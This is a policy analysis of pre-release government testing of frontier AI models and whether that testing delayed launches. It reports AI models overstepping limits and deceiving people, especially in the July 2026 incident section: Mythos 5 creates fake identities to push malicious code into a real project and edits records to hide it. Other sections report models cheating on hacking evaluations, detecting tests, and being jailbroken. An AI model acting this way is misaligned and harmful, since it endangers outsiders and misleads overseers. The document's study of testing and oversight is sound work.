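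Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft had all made the White House commitments in 2023, but none had a memorandum with the US institute in August 2024. Neither did xAI, which had attended the Bletchley session and joined the Seoul commitments. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft belonged to the consortium that supported the institute's work, but membership did not commit them to hand over unreleased models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give early access only in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. For the twenty months in between, Google could launch a model that competed with OpenAI's and Anthropic's without having promised, as they had for their major models, to show it to the US institute first.

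## What the institutes did with their access

The terms of the August 2024 memoranda are secret, but the two institutes published accounts of two tests they carried out that autumn. The first was of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on October 22, 2024. Four weeks later US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes then called themselves, described their methods and results in a joint technical report. The model and its scores are long out of date, but the report explains in detail how government testers work on an unreleased model.

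### How the testers worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic gave the institutes a pre-release version of the model for a "limited period of access", whose length the institutes did not state. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two compared methods and findings. Staff began with trial runs on a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up that made the model seem weaker than it was. They corrected the instructions and software, ran the full tests, and still found a few bugs in the tasks when they reviewed the results. Testers therefore spend part of a short access period getting the tests to work.

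In many of the tests, the testers ran the model as an agent. Their software sent it a description of the task and the available tools. The model wrote out some reasoning and proposed an action, and the software carried it out on an isolated virtual computer and sent back the result. This repeated until the model finished the task or ran out of steps.

The testers counted a hacking task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A single attempt can be misleading, because a user who can check whether an answer works will try again.

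For comparison, the institutes also tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, which were already available to the public. A new model that can do no more than these adds little danger. The institutes had tuned their agents mainly for the two Claude models, which made the comparison unfair to OpenAI's. They accepted this because they would rather overestimate an advance in dangerous abilities than miss one.

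### What they found in each field

For biology, the US institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. It gave the model 1,166 questions in five categories and compared the results with those of PhD-level biologists. The model did clearly worse than the biologists in three categories, about as well at reading tables, and slightly better at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. The testers let the model write and run small programs for the sequence questions, and without these programs it scored well below the biologists. The questions covered ordinary research, not weapons. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings.

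The UK institute set the upgraded model 47 hacking challenges. Experts had written 32 of them privately, which reduced the risk that the answers were in the model's training data. Expert reviewers sorted the challenges by the skill they required. The upgraded model solved 90% of the 29 challenges at the lowest level, meant for someone with technical experience but little knowledge of security. The original Sonnet solved 82% and GPT-4o 52%. On the 14 challenges at the level of an apprentice with one to three years in the field, the upgraded model solved 36%, just one challenge more than the original's 29%, and GPT-4o solved none.

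When the model failed on its own, the UK testers sometimes gave it hints to find out how much human help it needed. On one apprentice-level challenge, the model still failed after a tester supplied the right strategy and part of the code.

The US institute used 40 challenges from public hacking competitions and allowed up to 100 steps per attempt. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13, one fewer than the best comparison model. No model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

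To test software skills, the US institute asked the model to improve the quality or speed of nine small AI systems. It scored the results on a scale where 100% meant matching the best human result. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57%, and the original averaged 46% according to the detailed results, or 48% according to the summary. The testers found no statistically significant difference between the two models. In the UK institute's software engineering tasks, the upgraded model succeeded 66% of the time and the original 64%. The UK testers acknowledged that they had not run some tasks the intended number of times and might have recorded some technical breakdowns as failures by the model.

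The tests of safeguards gave the clearest result. Both institutes tried jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and both got past the model's defences. The US institute got the model to comply with most harmful requests in every category it tested. The UK institute concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop "determined actors". Both added that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems. A regulator that objected to the upgraded Sonnet on this ground would have had the same reason to object to models already on sale.

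### The limits of the test

The institutes warned readers not to take the results as a sign that any model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had measured a narrow set of abilities with simple agents and had spent far less than it would cost to pay a person to do the same tasks. Customers would have much longer than the institutes had to find better techniques. The US overview, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, calls the findings preliminary and says more time and resources could have broadened them.

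A tester with a small computing budget can underrate a newer model by a wide margin, however long the developer waits. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that larger computing budgets led to higher success rates on hacking tasks, and that raising the limits even changed how fast frontier models seemed to be improving. This casts doubt on the testers' suggestion in the report that raising the step limit might have only a modest effect. They based it on a test in which cutting the limit from 100 steps to 50 lowered the model's score on the US hacking challenges by less than one percentage point.

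### The test of OpenAI's o1

The institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in much the same way, each running independent tests, and gave OpenAI their initial findings before the release. OpenAI released the model on December 5, 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The institutes published their second joint report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), on December 18. It covers biology, hacking and software development but not safeguards.

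The institutes tested "a version of" o1, and in the Sonnet report they warned that an updated model might produce different results. Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch. A law imposing a waiting period would have to specify whether a late change restarts the period. If a late change did not restart it, the developer could release a version that the testers had never examined.

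### Why testers want fewer safeguards

Safeguards make it harder to measure what a model can do. When a model refuses a question about a dangerous virus, testers can't tell whether it could have answered correctly. They could look for a jailbreak, but that takes up days of limited access, and some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. With a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse or has stripped of some protections, they can measure the ability directly. The result also indicates how much depends on the safeguards, since a model with little dangerous knowledge doesn't need strong ones.

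According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026, developers frequently give the US institute models with reduced or removed safeguards. The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Its agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where officials can ask about the real threats that British testers excluded from their questions in 2023.

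Testers looking for weaknesses in the safeguards need another kind of access. They work faster if they can see how the safeguards fit together and switch them off one at a time.

### The collaborations of 2025

On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of its work with the two institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a much longer and closer collaboration than the autumn 2024 tests.

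In May 2025 the UK institute began testing the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's products from helping anyone misuse biology. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of unreleased safeguards, models with some protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let them read the written reasoning of the AI models it uses to monitor for dangerous requests. It disabled some defences so that the testers could examine others separately, and suspended the system that would normally have banned their accounts.

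The two teams met about once a week through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. The institute would find a weakness, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguard, and the institute would try again. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or retraining the filters that detect harmful requests. According to OpenAI, the institute considered the full system substantially stronger by the end. The testers could still get past it, but only with sophisticated methods and so many suspicious attempts that OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker and banned the account.

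Besides the government testers' work, OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of internal and external testing of these safeguards. It described this testing further in the two products' system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and safety tests.

OpenAI argued that a continuing collaboration can achieve more than a single test before launch, and its own example supports this. A thirty-day waiting period would have covered about four of the weekly meetings, and the testers needed months to find weaknesses and check the fixes. But a legal minimum would not prevent a developer from starting earlier, and it would matter most when a developer did not want to collaborate.

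The US institute tested the security of ChatGPT Agent. Early access helped its staff learn how the system was built, and they later attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. At first they thought attackers could not exploit the flaws, but after further analysis they built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

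By then people were already using the product, but OpenAI could still repair it because it ran the service itself. If the testers had stopped at their first conclusion because of a deadline, they would have reported two bugs as harmless.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a voluntary relationship that began with consultations and grew into ongoing testing. Anthropic gave the institutes access to its systems at various stages of development. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, this included non-public configurations, internal security information, early versions of safeguards and data from its filters. Anthropic changed some of its defences in response to the findings. Both companies were describing their own conduct, and neither had much reason to publicise a weakness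 it had not fixed.

### What the UK institute reported

The UK AI Security Institute also published results. In November 2025 it described tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. It found no sabotage by three Anthropic models, including a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. It cautioned that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success, and that the institute's methods might not catch this. The institute could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5, which it also tested.

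In December 2025 the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used two years of evaluations to describe where AI development was heading. Combined results like these help a government plan, but they are less useful for deciding whether a particular model should be released next week.

The upgraded Sonnet had failed most of the apprentice-level hacking challenges. Eighteen months later, in spring 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Later that spring, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of those simulations from start to finish.

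Harder tests also made results difficult to interpret in new ways. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported finding models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that finds the hidden phrase by an unintended shortcut gets the same score as one that breaks into the network, unless someone reads the record of what it did. The institute was also testing the monitors that AI companies run internally.

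### The testing incident of July 2026

Testing can itself put outsiders at risk. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs in which staff set seven models to work on two simulated computer networks in order to compare the networks. Staff had switched off the developers' anti-hacking filters to measure the models' full ability. They had also left the models connected to the open internet, as a human attacker would be, so that the models could download tools. Both choices were common practice at the time.

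On the morning of July 28, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had stopped all the runs. They reviewed the records and found that in ten runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations. Nine of these involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had made 43 attempts at the challenge. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

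In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

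The activity had begun on July 25, three days before anyone noticed. The institute had general security monitoring but nothing designed to watch the test as it ran. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders, because the institute had assumed well-trained models would not need the instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to infer that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its limits. The prompt explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also exceeded their limits in some runs where they had all the information they needed.

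It was unclear whether the model understood that it was dealing with real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using simulated versions of the original test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers also ran a wider evaluation with 100 scenarios and found similar problems in models from other companies. They recommended that testers treat such attacks as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning describes the targets as simulated.

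Models sometimes have good evidence of where they are running. In April 2026 the institute reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. This makes any simulation's results harder to interpret, because a model that can detect a test might behave differently when its actions have real consequences.

UK AISI published its follow-up on October 23, the same day Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic noted that open internet access was no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute accepted that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. It had already promised tighter network controls, monitoring during each test, and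 checks that the agent could solve every task by the intended route.

UK AISI took a safer approach when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public release. Another AI model simulated the whole scenario, so no action could reach a real person or company. The testers again switched off the filters meant to block hacking. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked outsiders in the simulations more often than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had.

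A law that entitled testers to models without safeguards would also need rules for containing those models. Otherwise, a government could expose the public to a dangerous model during the waiting period meant to prevent this.

### Which findings reached the developers in time

For most findings, the published accounts do not show whether the developer received them before launch and changed anything as a result. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, but NIST did not say in its overview whether Anthropic made any changes in response. The institutes also shared "initial findings" on o1 before its release, but it is unclear what they learned afterwards.

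OpenAI disclosed more about its repairs in 2025, but it did not say how many of the UK institute's reports arrived before ChatGPT Agent went on sale, or whether it had dealt with all of them by then. It wrote that it had "triaged" the reports, which means sorting them by urgency and can include leaving some for later. Neither institute appears to have published a list of findings that a developer received and ignored.

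There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since describing an unfixed weakness would help attackers. But the institutes could publish how many serious problems they reported before each launch, and how many of those the developer had fixed by launch day, without describing the problems.

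## Whether testing before release delayed any release

The institutes could test a model for weeks without delaying its launch. Testing causes a de facto pause only if the developer would have released the model earlier without it. Outsiders rarely know when the launch would otherwise have happened, so a long test or a late launch is by itself weak evidence that testing caused a delay.

### When a test costs time

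Testing does not delay a release if the institutes finish while the developer is still preparing the model. It does delay the release if everything else is ready and the developer waits for the tests to finish, or if the tests reveal a fault and the developer holds the model back to fix it.

A simple formula gives the delay from waiting for tests to finish. Suppose that preparation takes p days, the testers get access on day a, and testing takes t days. If the developer chooses to wait for them, then:

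delay = the larger of 0 and (a + t − p)

Suppose a developer needs three weeks to prepare a model for release (p = 21) and gives testers access after one week (a = 7). A 10-day test would end on day 17 and cause no delay, while a 20-day test would end on day 27 and delay the release by 6 days. If the developer refused to wait for the 20-day test, it would release the model on day 21 with 6 days of testing left.

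Repairs can add to the delay. If the 10-day test reveals a fault that takes 8 days to fix, the model is ready on day 25, or 4 days late. But the developer can avoid many delays by giving testers access sooner. If they start on day 0, even the 20-day test ends a day before the planned launch.

Under a legal waiting period, the delay would be calculated from the length of the wait instead of the length of the test. Unless the regulator could end it early, a 30-day wait starting on day 7 would postpone a launch by 16 days, from day 21 to day 37, even if the testers had finished on day 17.

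### Nine releases, 2024 to 2026

Developers and institutes rarely publish the dates required for the formula. The table lists what is known about nine releases. The last column includes only delays that a developer or institute has publicly attributed to government testing.

| Model | Release | Government access before release | Start of access | Results published | Stated delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
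| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20, 2024 | UK | Not disclosed | Test mentioned in model card | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 22, 2024 | US and UK | Not disclosed | November 19, 2024 | None |
| o1 | December 5, 2024 | US and UK | Not disclosed | December 18, 2024 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | None for the UK; US unknown | After release (UK) | None known | None |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | None known | None |
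| GPT-5 | August 2025 | US and UK | May 2025 for UK tests of safeguards | Summary in system card | None |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | UK, according to a parliamentary question | Not disclosed | None known | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 (limited preview) | Unnamed government organisations | Not disclosed | UK results after the announcement | None |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | US and UK | Not disclosed | Summary in system card | None |

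Nobody has publicly attributed a delay in any of these releases to government testing. The date the institutes got access is public only for part of the work on GPT-5, so nobody outside the companies and institutes can calculate any delay.

Some signs suggest that testing overlapped with the developers' own preparation for release. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes Anthropic's statement that the UK institute tested "a near-final model" in June 2024. It infers that the testers had only shallow access, because Anthropic would probably have mentioned anything deeper. A shallow test would have been easy to fit into the last weeks before a launch.

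OpenAI also gave US AISI and UK AISI an early version of o1 in late 2024. The institutes reported that it lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release and had trouble using software tools. The testers adapted their own software to it, found that some problems remained, and reran the full set of tests. OpenAI was evidently still working on the model when it gave them access, so the testing may not have delayed the release.

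Customers could not read the institutes' findings on o1 or the upgraded Sonnet when the models launched. In the o1 system card, OpenAI mentioned the government tests but said they were "not included in this report".

### Launches with a known weakness

OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 provide better evidence, because they describe serious findings that the company had before launch.

OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-5 system card that the UK institute had found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals. OpenAI's separate monitoring system flagged the output from most of them, but one got past every layer of defence and, the company wrote, "is being patched". OpenAI released the model anyway, expecting to catch and ban anyone who tried to develop such an attack. That may have been a reasonable judgement of the risk, but OpenAI did not make a complete repair a condition of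 release.

FAR.AI, a private testing organisation, spent 80 hours over one week attacking GPT-5's safeguards and found several partial weaknesses. OpenAI wrote that it was acting on some of them and would strengthen the safeguards after launch.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 without the UK institute having confirmed that the model's final safeguards worked. The institute had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. Experts took six hours to develop it. According to OpenAI, the company then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute was set up incorrectly, so the testers could not verify that the final ones worked.

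OpenAI could have corrected the set-up and waited for another test. The card does not explain why the institute had not checked the final version by launch. Private testers had also attacked the safeguards, and OpenAI reported that the launch version blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had confirmed. This was some evidence that the safeguards worked, but it did not come from the government team that had broken them.

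Anthropic has described bigger repairs without saying when it made them. Government testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's filters missed them, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking that one attack. The company said testers had found weaknesses both before and after deployment, but it did not say when they found this one. The restructuring could have delayed a launch only if testers found the jailbreak before that launch.

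### Releases without early access

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025. Five months later, British lawmakers accused the company of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), they objected that Google had published safety information late and had refused to confirm whether government bodies had helped test the model. A Google spokesperson replied that the company's models underwent safety checks, including by the UK institute, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception".

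The reply did not include the dates of the checks. Google told TIME that it shared the model with the institute only after the March release, so the UK tests could not have delayed that launch. They may still have informed later versions, since Google first released the model as a preview.

The British government avoided criticising Google in public. In July 2025, a member of Parliament asked whether Google had kept its Seoul commitments on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The minister Feryal Clark answered that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that the institute was in continuing discussions with all the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

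Google apparently gave the institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3, before release. In January 2026, a parliamentarian referred to the company's "provision of pre-deployment access" for the model and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same for their latest models. Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on the models it was testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The public may never learn whether a test took place unless the developer discloses it.

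The evidence on xAI's Grok 4 is weaker. The model came out in July 2025, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported xAI's testing agreement with the US government in May 2026. But a company can share a model without a standing agreement, so a government may still have tested Grok 4 before launch.

Developers also decide which of their models are important enough for extra scrutiny. Fortune reported that in 2025 OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models did better on many tests. The 2024 memoranda covered "major new models", so a developer could use a similar argument to leave a model out of government testing.

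ITPro described Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, as the first Anthropic model to launch without UK testing, although Claude 3 reportedly also launched without it.

### OpenAI's shorter tests

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, but by then they sometimes had less than a week. One tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. The cuts affected both outside groups and OpenAI's own safety staff, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*.

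OpenAI told the newspaper that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the process, and that it still tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation can save a lot of time when testers repeat a standard set of questions, but it may help less when they have to invent a new attack or work out why a model failed.

When a developer spends less time preparing for launch, outside testers have less time to work without delaying it. Suppose a developer needs only 7 days to prepare and gives testers access on day 2. A 10-day test would end on day 12, so waiting for it would delay the launch by 5 days. With three weeks of preparation, the same test would not delay the launch. A developer in a hurry has to accept the delay, give testers access earlier or launch without all their results.

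OpenAI gave some outside testers more time. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI, spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 that summer, and the UK institute had been testing OpenAI's biological safeguards since May. Both efforts began after the newspaper's report came out, so they don't disprove it.

METR also pointed out that a delay might not have prevented the dangers it was looking for, such as a model copying itself without permission or sabotaging AI research, because these can arise while the developer is using the model internally. If METR had found a serious risk of this kind, the best time to act would already have passed when it got access.

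### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the hardest case to classify because Anthropic held the model back but did not attribute the decision to the government.

Early signs during training suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so before letting staff use it widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had never arranged such a review before. The first version became available to staff on February 24, 2026. Anthropic imposed this delay on itself, and it affected internal use, not the public release.

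Anthropic found that its Mythos model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On April 7, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which would use the model to secure important software. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), more than 40 organisations got access, but the general public did not.

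Government organisations were among the outside testers, and Anthropic included their results in its overall risk assessment. But it attributed the limited release to the hacking abilities it had observed in "our testing". The company had judged catastrophic risks to be low, and wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing them, did not require the restriction.

Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Without a planned date for general release, the formula has no value for p. Graham also said that Anthropic decided on the limited launch after tests inside the company and with a very small outside group produced "overwhelmingly clear" feedback. Officials may have contributed to that feedback, and the company had briefed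 the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. But Anthropic would probably have restricted the model without their input, since its own tests had already produced the alarming findings.

Mythos Preview is therefore evidence that testing can keep a model from the public, but probably not that government testing did so. The case most closely resembles a release delayed to fix problems, since Anthropic said it wanted to develop new safeguards first and try them on less powerful models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that nine weeks later the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards for general use.

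OpenAI made GPT-5.5 widely available but restricted the most sensitive hacking help to approved users. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* cites some sceptics who noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. The UK institute had found both models capable of completing the same simulated attack, but the companies made opposite decisions about general release. Their choice of safeguards and tolerance for risk seem to have influenced those decisions more than the government's scores did.

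US officials may have delayed the next stage of the Mythos preview. In late April, Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations, bringing the total to about 120, but the White House objected because of security concerns and doubts about the company's computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing new participants with the government, as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported.

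On June 2 the company added about 150 organisations, more than twice as many as in the disputed plan. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) described several weeks of work beforehand with the US government, existing partners and the security industry. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported the objection on April 29, 34 days before the expansion, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Anthropic did not disclose when it had hoped to expand, so the objection may have delayed the expansion by more or less than 34 days. Any delay would have come from officials' opposition, not from unfinished tests.

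### Hidden delays or no effect

No delay has been publicly acknowledged. Developers may have planned their launches around government testing, so outsiders saw no postponement, or they may have launched when they would have anyway and used whatever findings arrived in time.

The formula does not count a delay that the developer has already built into its plan. If the developer with 21 days of preparation expects the 20-day test, sets its launch for day 27 from the start and launches on schedule, the formula gives a delay of zero, even though the developer would have launched 6 days sooner without the test.

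Some evidence supports this explanation. In early 2024, developers asked the UK institute how long its tests would take. OpenAI later met with the institute's staff roughly weekly, and Anthropic was in daily contact with government testers during critical phases. A company working that closely with testers could easily take their schedule into account. It might also keep quiet about a short delay to avoid revealing its launch plans to competitors.

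Close contact with testers helps a developer avoid delay, because the developer can fix problems while other work continues. Evidence that testing led to useful fixes therefore does not show that it delayed a release.

The case that government testing had little or no effect on launch dates is based on how developers acted when time ran short. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro before giving it to the UK institute. OpenAI released GPT-5 while still fixing a weakness that allowed a complete jailbreak, and GPT-5.5 before the institute had verified the final safeguards. Developers also had a reason to publicise any launch they delayed for government testers, since the delay would have helped them argue that voluntary arrangements worked. Anthropic readily announced that it was restricting Mythos Preview.

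Government testing probably caused few long delays before June 2026, although it may have shifted some launches by days. The evidence is strongest that developers did not routinely delay release until they had fixed every serious problem the institutes found. It is much weaker on whether they chose slightly later dates to give the testers more time.

Dated launch plans would help settle the question, especially plans written before a developer had agreed on a testing schedule. If a developer moved its launch from May 3 to May 10 and cited unfinished government tests in the accompanying messages, that would show a seven-day de facto pause. If the date never moved, or moved because of a shortage of computing power, testing would not have delayed the release. Investigators would also need to know when the testers got access, when they reported each serious finding and when the developer finished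 the repairs.

Without those documents, researchers could compare how long similar models took to get from the end of training to release with and without government access. They could compare Google's launches before and after its US agreement of May 2026, or Anthropic's launch of Mythos 5.1 without UK testing with its earlier launches. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cautioned that skipping the tests may have been a single decision and not a new policy. A faster launch would not prove that UK testing had slowed earlier ones, because a minor upgrade needs less preparation and a company may hurry to match a competitor. Researchers would need many launches to separate these causes, and the companies would have to disclose when they finished training each model.

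## What voluntary access lacked and whether that mattered

In 2024 and 2025, the institutes could examine some frontier models before release, but developers didn't need anyone's permission to launch. The table compares the agreements from those years with the seven parts of an objection window.

| Part of an objection window | US and UK agreements in 2024 and 2025 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and duty to notify | US access covered "major new models", with no published definition; no law required notice to either institute | Partly present |
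| Bar on acting while the clock runs | No law against launching during tests; no published promise to wait | Missing in law; private terms unknown |
| Duty to supply information | Developers chose to share models and technical details | Partly present |
| Power to object or extend | Institutes could only give feedback | Missing |
| Clearance if the regulator stays silent | Developers needed no clearance | Missing |
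| Penalties for acting early | None in law or in NIST's announcement | Missing in law; private terms unknown |
| Reasons and court review | Some published test reports, but no decision for a judge to review | Missing |

The voluntary agreements came closest to matching an objection window in the information they gave testers. By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing unreleased safeguards and internal documents, although either company could have stopped at any time. The agreements were weaker on notice, because if a developer left a model out of testing, an institute might not find out until the model launched.

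Two of the entries might change if NIST published the memoranda. A promise of ten days between access and launch would create a private waiting period, and a breach clause might include a mild penalty. Neither provision would have bound Google or xAI, which had not signed a memorandum.

The agreements did not provide for court review or for automatic clearance if an institute failed to respond in time. Developers lost nothing by this, because the institutes had no power over them. The agreements also lacked a ban on launching before the waiting period ended, a power to object to a launch, and penalties to enforce both, which the public had more reason to want.

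### The argument against access as a substitute

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, set out the case against voluntary access in May 2024, three months before the US memoranda. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected that safety institutes could not legally block a release, or make it conditional on further tests or new safeguards. The argument has four steps:

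1. A substitute for an objection window must be able to stop a dangerous release.
2. The institutes could only advise.
3. The developer therefore decided whether to release.
4. Competition gave the developer a reason to launch.

If a substitute for a legal waiting period must be able to stop a release, and the institutes could only advise, then voluntary access was not a substitute. Critics expected competition to lead developers to make bad decisions about releases.

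### Must a substitute be able to stop a release?

The Ada Lovelace Institute called testing "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute". That is too strong, because testers without any powers found two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent and OpenAI fixed them. The argument for a legal waiting period also requires only an objection window, which is a lighter system than pre-market approval.

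US merger agencies demand more information on only about 2% of notified deals, so their power to object matters mostly in the few cases where the agency and the companies disagree. Voluntary testing works well when the developer agrees with the testers, but to replace a legal waiting period it would also have to work when they disagree.

But a power to object is useful only if the regulator can tell which releases to stop. For the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), researchers interviewed 16 experts from developers, testing companies, universities and civil society between January and April that year. Many of the experts worried that imperfect tests would flag acceptably safe models as dangerous and miss harmful ones. They did not think test results would meet the standard for legal evidence, although a bad result could justify a closer investigation. The researchers judged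 that governments could at the time most readily use evaluations to explore risks in general, less readily to investigate a particular model or company, and least readily to decide whether a model could go on sale.

An institute with the power to object to a release in 2024 would have struggled to use it, because the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had weak safeguards but so did its competitors. More than a year later, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that safeguards had improved but that every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way. A rule against releasing any model with breakable safeguards would have blocked all of them. To write a more selective rule, officials would have had to decide how much risk to accept, which some of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees considered a political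 question, not a technical one.

The lack of power to block a release probably made little difference in 2024 and 2025. Neither institute appears to have said publicly that it wanted to stop one. The evidence is thin because most findings are secret, and it is a poor guide to later models with much stronger hacking abilities. The Ada Lovelace Institute expected tests to improve with investment and recommended giving regulators the means to block models that appeared unsafe.

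### How much force advice had

The institutes could only advise, and developers kept control of release decisions. The trade association techUK (2024) told its members that the UK institute meant its evaluations as early warnings of potential harm and described itself as a "supplementary layer of oversight". The lawyer Whittaker, summarising a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, listed the lack of regulatory powers as a common feature of the first safety institutes in the UK, the United States and Japan.

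Defenders of voluntary testing can reply that a government's advice is hard to ignore. A developer that launches despite a warning risks a scandal if the harm occurs, and may prompt the government to legislate.

Ignoring a warning from testers can cause a scandal only if the public learns of it. The UK institute kept its methods confidential and published only selected results, for reasons including security and commercial secrecy. The two joint reports of 2024 came out after the models were on sale. A developer could therefore overrule the testers with little immediate risk of publicity.

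Public criticism may have persuaded a company to grant access once. After British lawmakers criticized Google over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company apparently gave the UK institute its next major model before release, though it may have had other reasons. The criticism concerned access and disclosure, so this case does not show that a company would cancel a launch to avoid embarrassment.

The threat of legislation weakened over the same period, leaving developers with less reason to fear new laws at the end of 2025 than in the summer of 2024. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. By December 2025, the government had opted for a lighter touch than it once planned, according to *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025). In the United States, Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill and President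 Trump revoked the 2023 executive order.

The threat of legislation remained. Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He defended the voluntary system by saying that the institute was already getting early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. That is a good answer to complaints about access, but it doesn't address what the institute could do if it found a serious danger.

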